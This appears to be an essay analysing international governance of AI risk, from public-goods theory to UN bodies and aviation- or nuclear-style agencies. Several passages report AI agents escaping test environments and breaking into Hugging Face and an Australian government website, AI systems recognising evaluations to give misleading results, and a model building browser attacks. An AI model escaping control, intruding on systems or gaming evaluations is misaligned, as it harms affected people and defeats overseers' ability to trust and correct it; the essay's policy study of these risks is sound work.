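Cyberattacks spread through software that people use everywhere. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model identified the weaknesses by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. Firefox has more than 200 million users, and an attacker who does the same can choose victims in any country.

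Spies already appear to be using AI for cyber operations. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites a large espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025, that AI conducted almost entirely by itself. It also mentions reports that suspected Chinese operators had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen is a consultancy that wants the United States to speed up its own AI cyber operations, so its account should be treated with some caution. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Lambert was calmer about a wave of serious software flaws that came to light in October. He thought the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, but took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

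Unlike the other problems, competition can undermine a state's safeguards without anything harmful crossing its border. Suppose one government makes its developers run slow and expensive safety tests. Developers elsewhere skip the tests, release sooner and win the customers. The government expects this, so it weakens the rule or never passes it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same pressure on institutions that favour stronger safeguards but fear losing ground to faster rivals. The News International reported that at the September meeting the United States described itself as the leader in frontier superintelligence and rejected international controls. That position gives it a reason not to slow down before others do.

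*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates such races from wider failures to cooperate. Cooperation can fail even when nobody is racing, for example when one government negotiates safety standards and the next one abandons them. An agreement that removes the fear of falling behind might end a race, but it would not stop a later government that dislikes the agreement from abandoning it.

Bengio's claim that the companies could slow down if they chose to is in tension with this line of argument. If he is right, and if the main competitors are in one country, that country's government could end much of the race by itself. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he immediately added that "we shouldn't count on it", but doubting that the companies will act does not show that their government cannot make them.

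### What one state can still stop

A single state can sometimes contain a risk that crosses borders. The Australian breach crossed the Pacific, but closer supervision of one company in California might have prevented it. The table compares what the governments at each end of a route can do.

| Route | The state where it starts | The state where it lands |
|---|---|---|
| Agents acting over networks | Can supervise the developer and its tests | Can only defend its own systems |
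| Published weights | Can stop publication beforehand; can do little afterwards | Can restrict use at home, but not copying abroad |
| Stolen weights | Can require better security; can do little after a theft | Can do almost nothing to prevent it |
| A pathogen made with AI | Can act before the release | Can limit the damage with surveillance and vaccines |
| A cyberattack using AI | Can pursue the attackers, if it finds them and wants to | Can repair weaknesses and limit the damage |
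| Competition | Can slow down first, at a cost | Can match the restraint or take advantage of it |

"No state can contain AI risk alone" can therefore mean two things. The first is that no state can protect itself alone, which the right-hand column strongly supports, since every country with computers and people is exposed to what others do. The second is that no single state could have stopped the harm. This is doubtful for the incidents of 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both American companies and one government had legal authority over both.

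It is harder to explain why that government would use its authority for everyone's benefit. It would suffer much of the political damage from slowing its own companies, while people in other countries would gain much of the safety. Economists call this a public goods problem and have studied it for decades.

### Weakest links, total effort and single best efforts

A public good is something that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A stable climate is a global example. Countries tend to supply too little of such goods because each benefits from the others' work whether or not it contributes. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply this to AI developers, since a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit. They warn that the fit is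 imperfect because some safety techniques also make models more capable, so governments may want to keep them from rivals.

Barrett showed that global public goods differ in whose effort counts. For some, the country that does least determines how much everyone gets. He calls these weakest links, and his clearest example is the eradication of a disease, which a single country can prevent. For others the total counts, as with greenhouse gases, where a tonne cut in one place has the same effect as a tonne cut in another. For a third group one successful effort is enough. Researchers in the United States developed the polio vaccines, largely for Americans, and the whole world then used them. In his later book, *Why cooperate?*, he names the three types weakest links, aggregate efforts and single best efforts, and adds a chapter on mutual restraint, meaning agreement on what states ought not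 to do.

Research into controlling AI looks like a single best effort. If one laboratory found a reliable method, everybody could use it. On roughly these grounds, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a joint international safety project with exceptional computing power and access to models, since safety research might otherwise be underfunded. However, one country could invent a polio vaccine, but eradicating polio requires every country to use it. A method for controlling AI would likewise protect people only where developers adopted it, and they might not if it was slow or expensive.

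Preventing a single catastrophic release looks more like a weakest-link problem. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in this class because a pathogen released anywhere threatens everyone. He expects countries to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage to themselves, for example by stockpiling vaccines. The equivalent for AI would be governments securing their own networks but not regulating their AI developers.

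Even projects with very high returns can be underfunded. Eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million more than controlling it, and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Poor countries paid two thirds of the cost of eliminating the disease within their borders, and Barrett calls the voluntary contributions from others miserly.

The smallpox campaign needed every country because any of them could harbour the virus. AI is different. A country with no advanced developers and few chips cannot train a frontier model, so its carelessness about training such models harms nobody. The weakest link is therefore one of the states that could build or run a dangerous system, and the number of such states is a factual question.

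Ordinary cyberattacks and smaller incidents are closer to a total-effort problem, since each one prevented is a gain. Competition is too, because a state that restrains its AI developers may push work abroad. Barrett notes a similar effect with pollution, where dirty industry can move from countries that cut pollution to others, which then pollute more.

AI safety is thus several goods at once, so a single label can't settle how many states it needs. Barrett offers a more useful test for a good that is either supplied or not. If the country that gains most would benefit by more than the good costs, it has reason to pay for all of it. If that country's benefit is less than the cost, but all the countries' benefits together are greater, they have to share the cost or go without. The United States alone gained enough from polio vaccines to justify their cost, whereas European countries built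 the CERN particle physics laboratory together.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the world has ten frontier developers, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of a serious escape, in which a system gets out of its developer's control and does major damage. Suppose too that the escapes are independent, so one makes another no more or less likely. Each developer then has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding a serious escape that year, and the chance that all ten do is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 81.7 per cent. That leaves about an 18.3 per cent chance of at least one escape.

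Governments can require precautions that cut a developer's risk to a tenth, or 0.2 per cent. The result depends on who requires them.

| Who acts | Yearly chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.3% |
| One state, hosting five of the ten developers | 10.5% |
| One state, hosting nine of the ten | 3.75% |
| Every state, covering all ten | 2.0% |
| One state hosting five, while the other five hurry and double their risk to 4% | 19.3% |
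| One state hosting nine, while the tenth developer is reckless, with a 20% risk | 21.4% |

The strongest support for this argument is that the state with five developers could shut them all down and still face a 9.6 per cent chance of an escape from a foreign developer. If competition makes the foreign developers careless, and the risk from each rises above about 3.8 per cent, the world is in more danger than if the state had done nothing.

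The state with nine developers, by contrast, gets almost nine tenths of the reduction that all states could achieve together, even if it acts alone. If an escape anywhere would cost this state $100 billion, its own precautions would be worth about $14.5 billion a year to it, and it should pay for them without any treaty if they cost less than that. The state with five would gain only about $7.8 billion from doing the same. If the precautions cost $10 billion in each case, the state with nine would go ahead and the state with five would wait for others.

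The example also shows that a problem can change from one of Barrett's types to another. When the developers' risks are small and similar, they roughly add up, and any reduction helps. If one developer is reckless, the problem becomes a weakest link, because the other nine cannot bring the total risk below 20 per cent however careful they are.

The result also depends on whether the developers' risks are independent. Developers use similar methods and may share the same blind spots, so that whatever defeats one company's precautions defeats them all. In the extreme case, where a shared cause sets off every escape, the chance of at least one escape equals that of the least careful developer. It would start at 2 per cent, rather than 18.3 per cent, and stay there until every developer had taken precautions. No state could lower it alone, and an escape would come from several places at once.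 Real developers are probably somewhere between full independence and this extreme, which makes the state with nine developers less self-sufficient than the table suggests.

### Developers, chips and open-weight models in 2026

Among the most capable models, the situation in late 2026 is closer to the case with nine developers in one state than to the case with five. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place in October, with Google's best model and another of Anthropic's tied just behind them. All three companies are American. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record.

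Computing power is almost as concentrated. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, leaving less than a fifth for all other states. These figures cover where the chips went and don't show who may use them. A foreign company can rent chips in the United States, and an American company can run chips abroad.

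The danger can also spread while computing power stays concentrated. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to the same newsletter. If every country's share stayed the same, the amount outside the United States would double just as fast. A state that could not train a dangerous model this year might manage it in two years without increasing its share, because training such a model takes a certain amount of computing power regardless of how the state ranks.

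Open-weight models weaken the comparison with the nine-developer state more than chips do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long they took to match the scores of proprietary models already on the market. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases mostly fell in the same range: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

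Other measures show open-weight models lagging further behind closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag from January 2026 at four months on its general score. Cyber abilities matter more for harm across borders. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the leading closed models from about half a year earlier. AISI estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It later found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks used to test attacks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

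These figures may still understate the gap between open and proprietary models. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 tests on the forum LessWrong, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on tests whose questions were not public. The comparison suggests that some open models do better on tests their developers can see. Raschka also counts only from the day a proprietary model went on sale, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

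The evidence suggests that a dangerous ability becomes available to anyone with the right hardware two to ten months after the first company sells it. During that time, a state that hosts the leading developers can contain much of the risk on its own, but it loses that ability once copies of the weights are on computers all over the world. AISI treats the gap as advance notice of what will soon be available without a closed developer's protections. Defenders can use the time to repair software and prepare for attacks, although the Firefox test shows that repairs give attackers clues before they reach users.

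The facts of 2026 therefore support a limited version of the argument. No state can keep itself safe from AI on its own, and no state can contain an ability for long once open-weight models have it. But one state has far more power than any other over when new dangers appear, and calling the problem global can obscure that state's share of the responsibility. Blomquist and colleagues similarly warn that broad cooperation must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and their governments.

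### Two states, fifteen or 193

The best reply to Bengio is that an agreement between two states may be enough, even though no state can contain AI risk alone. Reuters called the United States and China the two dominant players in AI in its report on the September meeting. If one of them hosts nine developers in the worked example and the other hosts one, an agreement between the two lowers the yearly risk to 2.0 per cent. Adding the other 191 UN members would not lower it further.

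Two states may also cooperate more easily than fifteen, for reasons Barrett's chapter explains. No police force can enforce agreements between states, so an agreement holds only if its members can punish a cheat, usually by withdrawing their own cooperation. With two members this is simple. If Canada stops cleaning up the Great Lakes, the United States can stop too, and Canada loses what it wanted from the deal. With many members, those who stop cooperating to punish one state also lose the benefits they were getting from each other. They are tempted to keep cooperating anyway, and the cheat knows it. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, other countries still implemented it.

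The first of two answers to this objection is that the lag is short, so the number of places from which harm can come will not stay small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all ten developers have taken their precautions, but twenty groups in other countries run open-weight models of similar ability, each with a 2 per cent risk. The yearly chance of an escape rises from 2.0 to 34.6 per cent. Even a successful deal between two governments would then cover a shrinking part of the problem.

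This answer is weaker than it looks, because the strongest open-weight models in Raschka's comparison come from the same two countries. The United States and China could agree to ban the publication of weights for models above a certain level of ability, which would slow the spread at its source. They would give up real benefits, since open models let people run AI privately, adapt it and study its safety. They also could not withdraw weights that are already public, and the agreement would have to last while other countries acquired more chips. A deal between the two states would therefore be incomplete but not pointless, and the lag makes it urgent.

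The other answer is that countries affected by AI have a right to a say in how it is governed. An AI agent could break into hospitals, banks and government websites in countries without an AI industry, and people there could catch an engineered disease. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, Guterres complained that whole societies were being experimented on "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. Bengio told the Council that everyone should make the decisions that affect everyone. In November Guterres warned the Council that military uses of AI were within reach of non-state armed groups as well as states, as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such groups often operate in countries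 that build no advanced AI.

Hearing from potential victims sometimes reduces the risk, though a defender of the two-state view could argue that it does not. Hugging Face knew about its break-in before OpenAI did. A government whose systems an agent has entered may also know first, and the states that host developers will learn of it sooner if that government has somewhere to report it. Potential victims also do much of the repair and monitoring that limits the damage after an attack.

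Still, a right to be heard is not an argument for the Security Council in particular, since 178 of the UN's 193 members have no seat on it at any given time. Australia, the clearest state victim of the summer's incidents, had no seat when Bengio spoke.

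## The case for using the UN's universal and specialised bodies

Every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly, and many governments would rather deal with AI there or in the UN's specialised agencies. They argue that AI affects schools, hospitals, jobs, trade and human rights as well as security, so the Security Council, which spends most of its time on wars, would address only part of it. They also think states are more willing to follow rules they helped write. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Assembly in September 2026 that AI needed rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

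The Council's membership is a bigger problem for AI than for most subjects. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the expert group that the Assembly set up to assess the technology. A serious rule would have to restrain both governments, and either could veto it because both countries are permanent members. The Assembly could adopt a text despite their objections, but that would not necessarily change what their companies do.

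Having many states help write the rules matters little for frontier model training, where few states could break them, and more for incident reporting, which needs help from any country that an AI agent might reach. As computing power spreads, more governments will host systems that the rules have to cover, and they may resent rules that others wrote before they had such systems.

### China's position and the fear of exclusion

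Fu Cong, China's ambassador, put much of this case to the Council on 23 September 2026. He said every state had the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services, according to Xinhua. He objected to exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, because they hold back smaller states and split technical standards until systems no longer work together. He called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with more representation for developing countries.

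Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address both the risks that arise within AI systems and those that come from their use. He did not ask the Council to drop the subject, but two months later he was more pointed. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) quotes him telling the Council that states should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security".

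China made this complaint well before any AI agent broke out of a test. At the Council's first AI meeting in 2023, China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of building exclusive clubs to obstruct others' technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’*. *AI is not a cake for a small group of people* (Zhang, 2024) takes its title from Fu's remark to members in December 2024. China has an obvious interest in making this argument, since it wants access to foreign technology and its companies publish the strongest open-weight models. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it helps explain why Chinese diplomats talk so much about barriers to technology.

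China has also been building its own body. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Fu presented it to the Council as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI and invited others to join. Any country can join, but it is separate from the UN and has far fewer signatories than the UN's 193 members. China may see the two as complementary, but a government that wanted the UN to be the main channel could reasonably ask why it needed another.

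Developing countries have their own reasons for wanting a wider forum. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the September meeting that these countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). A year earlier, Somalia's president warned the Council of "digital colonialism", and Sierra Leone's foreign minister compared AI with past technologies that harmed Africa, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

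Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but told the Council that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that if a few countries set the pace and restrict everyone else, a safety policy becomes a way to exclude them. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) also quotes him as saying that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". He wanted UN forums open to every state.

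The worry has some basis in current practice. The Scientific Panel noted that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded their own risk thresholds. That may be prudent, but it means a private company decides which foreign hospitals, banks and government departments get the model. The Panel also found that most UN members depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. Those members therefore cannot tell whether a restriction protects them or only someone's commercial interests.

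Yet the governments outside the leading AI powers disagree among themselves. According to Jahangir and Hendrix's round-up, Türkiye's president asked for a UN convention on AI, while India's foreign minister stressed each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem. Nigeria's vice president said "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina's president opposed any regulation in advance. Liberia wanted the Council to act, as its ambassador's speech in September showed. A forum that includes all of these governments will have more legitimacy than the Council, but it will not easily produce a strict rule.

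They also tend to want something different from what Bengio asked for. The organisers of the UN's first worldwide meeting on AI governance collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, data and computing power, while most other groups put safety first. Reuters cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions. A government that fears missing that gain will understandably not treat losing control of an AI model as its first problem.

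### What the UN already has

The Assembly and the agencies have built up a good deal of machinery, most of it since 2024.

| Body or process | Who takes part | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | All UN members | Record political commitments | Create legal duties |
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Assess evidence and publish reports and briefs | Inspect a company, or study military AI |
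| Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | Compare policies and air disagreements | Bind anyone, or deal with military AI |
| Assembly resolutions on military AI | All UN members | Recommend steps and start talks | Bind states |
| Autonomous weapons talks | States that have joined a treaty on conventional weapons | Draft rules by consensus | Outvote a state that objects |
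| Permanent cybersecurity mechanism | All UN members | Develop norms for how states behave online | Punish a breach |
| ITU and UNESCO | Member states; companies also join in the ITU's work | Set voluntary standards, give guidance and train officials | Compel a developer |

The Global Digital Compact is the political starting point for the UN's work on civilian AI. World leaders adopted it in 2024 with the broader Pact for the Future, and in the Compact they decided to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Pact's only commitment on military AI was to keep assessing its risks, according to Security Council Report.

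The Scientific Panel has 40 members from 37 countries, who serve three-year terms. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and the other three permanent members of the Council have one each. Eight members are African, the same one-fifth share as on the Council, but no Panel member has a veto. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

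The Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 gave governments much of the evidence that Bengio later took to the Council. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes did not. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Other findings concerned children's safety, jobs, languages that AI serves badly, and chatbots linked to mental health crises and deaths. A Security Council report on AI would probably have left out most of these, which supports the claim that the universal bodies cover more of the subject.

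The Panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Eleven weeks after the Geneva meeting, however, Bengio asked the Security Council for the licensing of frontier AI. He was entitled to his opinion, and other members of the Panel did not have to share it, but his request gives governments that dislike licensing a reason to question the Panel's neutrality, on which most of its value depends.

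On 21 September 2026, two days before the Council met, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face. The brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had come together in a real system that summer. The Panel suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as corporate governance, though it did not predict a severe loss of control. The Assembly's own experts had therefore supplied an argument for taking the subject to the Council.

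Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel's brief presented a failure of company oversight as a technical mystery and neglected the ordinary remedy of holding companies liable. They also criticise the Panel as opaque and question why it chose this incident first. Their complaint about framing is partly fair, though the Panel did name neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Poor security explains how the agents got out, and their training helps explain why they tried. If poor security matters more, national courts could provide much of the remedy without a new international body.

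The larger gap is in the Panel's mandate, because the Assembly limited both the Panel and the Dialogue to civilian AI. The Panel therefore left out autonomous weapons and the military misuse of chemical and biological technology. Amodei's main example before the Council was AI-made biological weapons. The Panel can examine what a terrorist might do with a model, which it lists among the things that science understands poorly, but it cannot examine the same danger in a state's weapons programme.

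The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN presented it as the first meeting on AI governance with a seat for every country. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations from outside government. At least 30 UN members sent no delegation, but nearly eleven times as many countries took part as sit on the Security Council.

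The session produced a written summary by the two chairs, covering the AI divide, human rights, children and the need for more computing power and skills in poorer countries. Participants in a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were mildly positive. Several saw the session as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found the talk abstract. They also noted that the Assembly has provided for only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Because the forum may cease to exist after that session, it is poorly placed to supervise anything.

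**Weapons and cyberspace.** The Assembly has dealt with military AI separately, adopting a resolution in December 2024. Guterres followed with a report that asked states to start a dedicated process open to all of them, according to the United Nations transcript of his 2025 remarks to the Council. Progress has been slow, with states still at the stage of informal exchanges in June 2026, eighteen months after the resolution. At those exchanges, China's disarmament ambassador called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

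The talks on autonomous weapons have taken far longer. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. About 100 countries had pushed for negotiations on a binding treaty but did not get them, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Guterres had wanted such a treaty finished by the end of 2026. The United States and Russia both resisted binding rules, and because the talks require consensus, each could in effect block a treaty, as it can in the Council.

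The UN's permanent mechanism on cybersecurity also works by consensus. States agreed to create it in July 2025 to replace a series of temporary working groups and continue their work on how states should behave online. One of the eleven voluntary norms asks governments not to knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. This norm nearly covers the Australian case, but the words "knowingly" and "internationally wrongful" exclude it. Nobody has suggested that Washington knew what OpenAI's agent was doing, and a private company's accident is not normally an act of its government. States could extend the norm to require supervision of companies that test AI agents, and the mechanism would be a natural place to propose this.

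The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, works on technical standards and held a workshop on testing AI models at its July 2026 summit. It also launched a commission of about 44 people, whose members include presidents and executives such as Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The commission chose the 2.2 billion people still offline as its priority. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, persuaded its members to adopt a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 and helps governments assess how ready they are for the technology. Both agencies are useful to governments writing their first AI laws, but they have no authority over AI laboratories.

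### Guterres's speech of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. In his speech, Guterres pointed members towards the Assembly's bodies. He said the Global Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Scientific Panel gives them all the same evidence. "We must use them to build effective cooperation", Xinhua quotes him as saying.

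He said this cooperation should lead countries to agree on common minimum standards for frontier AI, common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks, and the safeguards those risks require. They would then work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by "credible and independent oversight". He had asked for the common standards and methods in Geneva in July, but his call for independent oversight of the whole framework went further than his remarks there.

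The Council had a narrower part in this plan. Guterres said it had a special duty to ensure that competition over new technologies did not destabilise international peace and security, and that the countries with the most advanced AI had the greatest responsibility. He did not ask members to write rules for frontier models. Besides escaped AI systems, his list of dangers to peace included AI on the battlefield, the spread of falsehoods, and a race that was increasing demand for minerals, energy and water.

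Under this division of labour, bodies in which every country has a seat would make the general rules, and the Council would deal with rivalry between powerful states. That is sensible in principle, but the rivalry is one of the main obstacles to the rules. A government that fears falling behind will resist strict standards in any forum. Guterres also did not explain who would carry out the independent oversight or how they would gain access to companies' systems. According to the United Nations text of his Geneva speech in July, he had also set the UN a development programme, including a global fund for AI skills, data and computing power and a network of training centres for which more than 20 states had put forward candidates. Poorer countries may support strict safety rules more readily if the money for the fund arrives.

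### A new agency on the nuclear or aviation model

A new international agency could provide the oversight. Guterres has been sympathetic to the idea since at least 2023. Finland and Norway revived it on 21 September 2026 with a call for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and the "exploration" of an international institution. The Norwegian government counted 22 leaders in support, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. The request to explore an institution is modest and leaves open what that body would do, although the two usual models would have very different functions.

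The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear technology for medicine, farming and power, and its inspectors check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The inspections work because the material is physical and scarce. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so its inspectors can weigh what a country has, compare it with the records and ask about anything missing.

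AI chips are the nearest equivalent. They are physical, few companies make the best ones, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them in data centres that are hard to hide. An AI agency could count chips and ask their owners what they were using them for. It could not keep count of finished models in the same way, because someone can quickly copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. A count of OpenAI's chips would not have revealed the trouble in July 2026 either. It was already widely known that the company had a large cluster, and the problem was how it was running its tests. Inspectors would have needed access to the test set-up and the agents' logs during the tests.

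The political bargain behind the IAEA may carry over to AI better than its inspections. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear technology in return. A similar exchange for AI would offer computing power, training and access to advanced models to countries that accepted inspections and safety rules, which would directly answer Pakistan's objection. But the nuclear bargain let five recognised nuclear powers, the permanent members of the Security Council, keep their weapons and put everyone else under inspection. Many governments would see an AI agency that inspected newcomers and exempted the countries now leading in AI as the gatekeeping they fear.

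An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would still have to take its hardest cases to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto action. This weakens the case for choosing the model as a way to avoid the Council. The IAEA cannot punish a country that breaks the rules. Its statute requires its board to report the matter to the Council and the General Assembly, and only the Council can then impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

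Aviation offers a model that depends less on the Security Council. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency founded under a 1944 convention, sets safety standards for aircraft, pilots and airports. Its members elect a governing council of 36 states, which adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and no state has a veto. National authorities license aircraft and crews. The agency audits how well they do it but doesn't ground planes. A country can refuse to accept another's certificates if they fall short of the minimum, so airlines that want to fly abroad benefit commercially from being based in a well-regulated country. The governing council also shows that a small body can write technical rules for nearly the whole world if the other states elect it and can challenge what it does.

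A similar system for AI could let each country license its own developers, with an international body auditing the national regulators. Countries could then close their markets to models from countries whose regulators failed the audit. This would put pressure on companies that sell widely, but much less on a laboratory testing a model it never means to release, as OpenAI was in July.

The rules on aircraft accidents fit the summer's events more closely. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and registered the aircraft can send representatives. The aim is to prevent future crashes, not to assign blame. Under similar rules for AI, Australia would have led the inquiry into the breach of its Medicare website, with American investigators and OpenAI's engineers taking part. Those rules would also need a duty to notify the affected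 country at once, because an intruding agent is much easier to miss than a crashed plane.

Aviation also has tests that reliably predict how an aircraft will behave, and AI has no equivalent. The Panel found that leading AI systems were getting better at recognising when they were in a test and could produce misleading results. A safety certificate based on such tests would be much less reliable than an aircraft's. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity gave governments a starting point, but that their practices might not be enough as AI agents became more autonomous and harder to monitor.

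Either agency would take time to create. The United States proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it came into being 43 months later, in July 1957. The Panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. If that continued for 43 months, the tasks would become roughly 70 to 1,700 times longer. The trend may well not last, but the calculation shows why governments could not design an agency around the models that existed when they started negotiating.

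### Advice without compulsion

The main objection to the universal bodies is that they can advise but not compel. The Panel can assess an incident but has no power to demand a company's records, and the Dialogue can hear 163 delegations but cannot require any of them to act. A new agency might have stronger powers, but only over states that agreed to join. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a statement quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. His objection applied to the Council and other forums alike, so moving the discussion to another body would not remove it.

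Supporters reply that evidence and shared norms have to come before enforcement. In UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, Ressa said, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." Governments that disagree about what counts as an AI incident can't write a law requiring companies to report one. Once most of the world accepts a standard, national regulators can put it into their own laws, and buyers can insist on it, without a Security Council decision.

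The treaties that protect the ozone layer are a good example of this sequence. In 1985 states signed a convention that committed them mainly to research and sharing information. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, with binding cuts in the chemicals responsible and restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. On climate change, governments have had an international scientific panel since 1988 and near-universal negotiations since the 1990s, yet global emissions kept rising for decades. In September Guterres compared the AI debate with climate change to argue that developing countries should have an equal voice in both. The comparison also suggests that governments can fail to act for a long time even when a good scientific panel reports to them.

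AI resembles the ozone problem in one useful way, because a small number of companies make the dangerous product. But substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals were on the way, and the chemicals' makers could profit from switching. Frontier AI has no safe substitute yet, and the leading companies and their governments expect to lose a great deal by slowing down. Strict limits on development are therefore closer to the climate problem, while the ozone comparison is more plausible for testing standards and incident reports, which would require much smaller sacrifices.

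The Panel's evidence dilemma also weakens the reply. If proof of a serious danger arrives only when it is too late to act, governments cannot always wait for agreed evidence before enforcing rules. The Panel concedes that dozens of rules and codes for AI already exist and that there is little evidence of how well they work, so another set of voluntary principles would add to a largely untested collection.

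Still, the Security Council's power to compel states is less useful than it appears if two of the states that most need compelling can block its use. The universal bodies have an advantage on work that requires no compulsion, and the incident reporting that the briefers all requested begins with some work of this kind. The Panel has offered to take on new tasks from member states. A majority of the Assembly could ask it to draft a common definition of an AI incident, and no permanent member could veto the request.

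## The case for leaving AI to national governments and small groups of states

The United States and Russia both want each state to make its own rules for AI, and either could veto any attempt by the Security Council to bind them. The US government thinks global control would slow a valuable technology and put unelected officials in charge of it, while Russia argues that AI in general is not the Council's business. The UK wants international rules, but it plans to start with a group much smaller than the UN's 193 members.

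### The American case against global control

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has put the American case to the Council twice. In September 2025 he rejected global governance of AI and said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later, after the summer's break-ins, he accepted that governments could talk about AI but warned against letting dialogue turn into governance. He added that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build a new global structure around it, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

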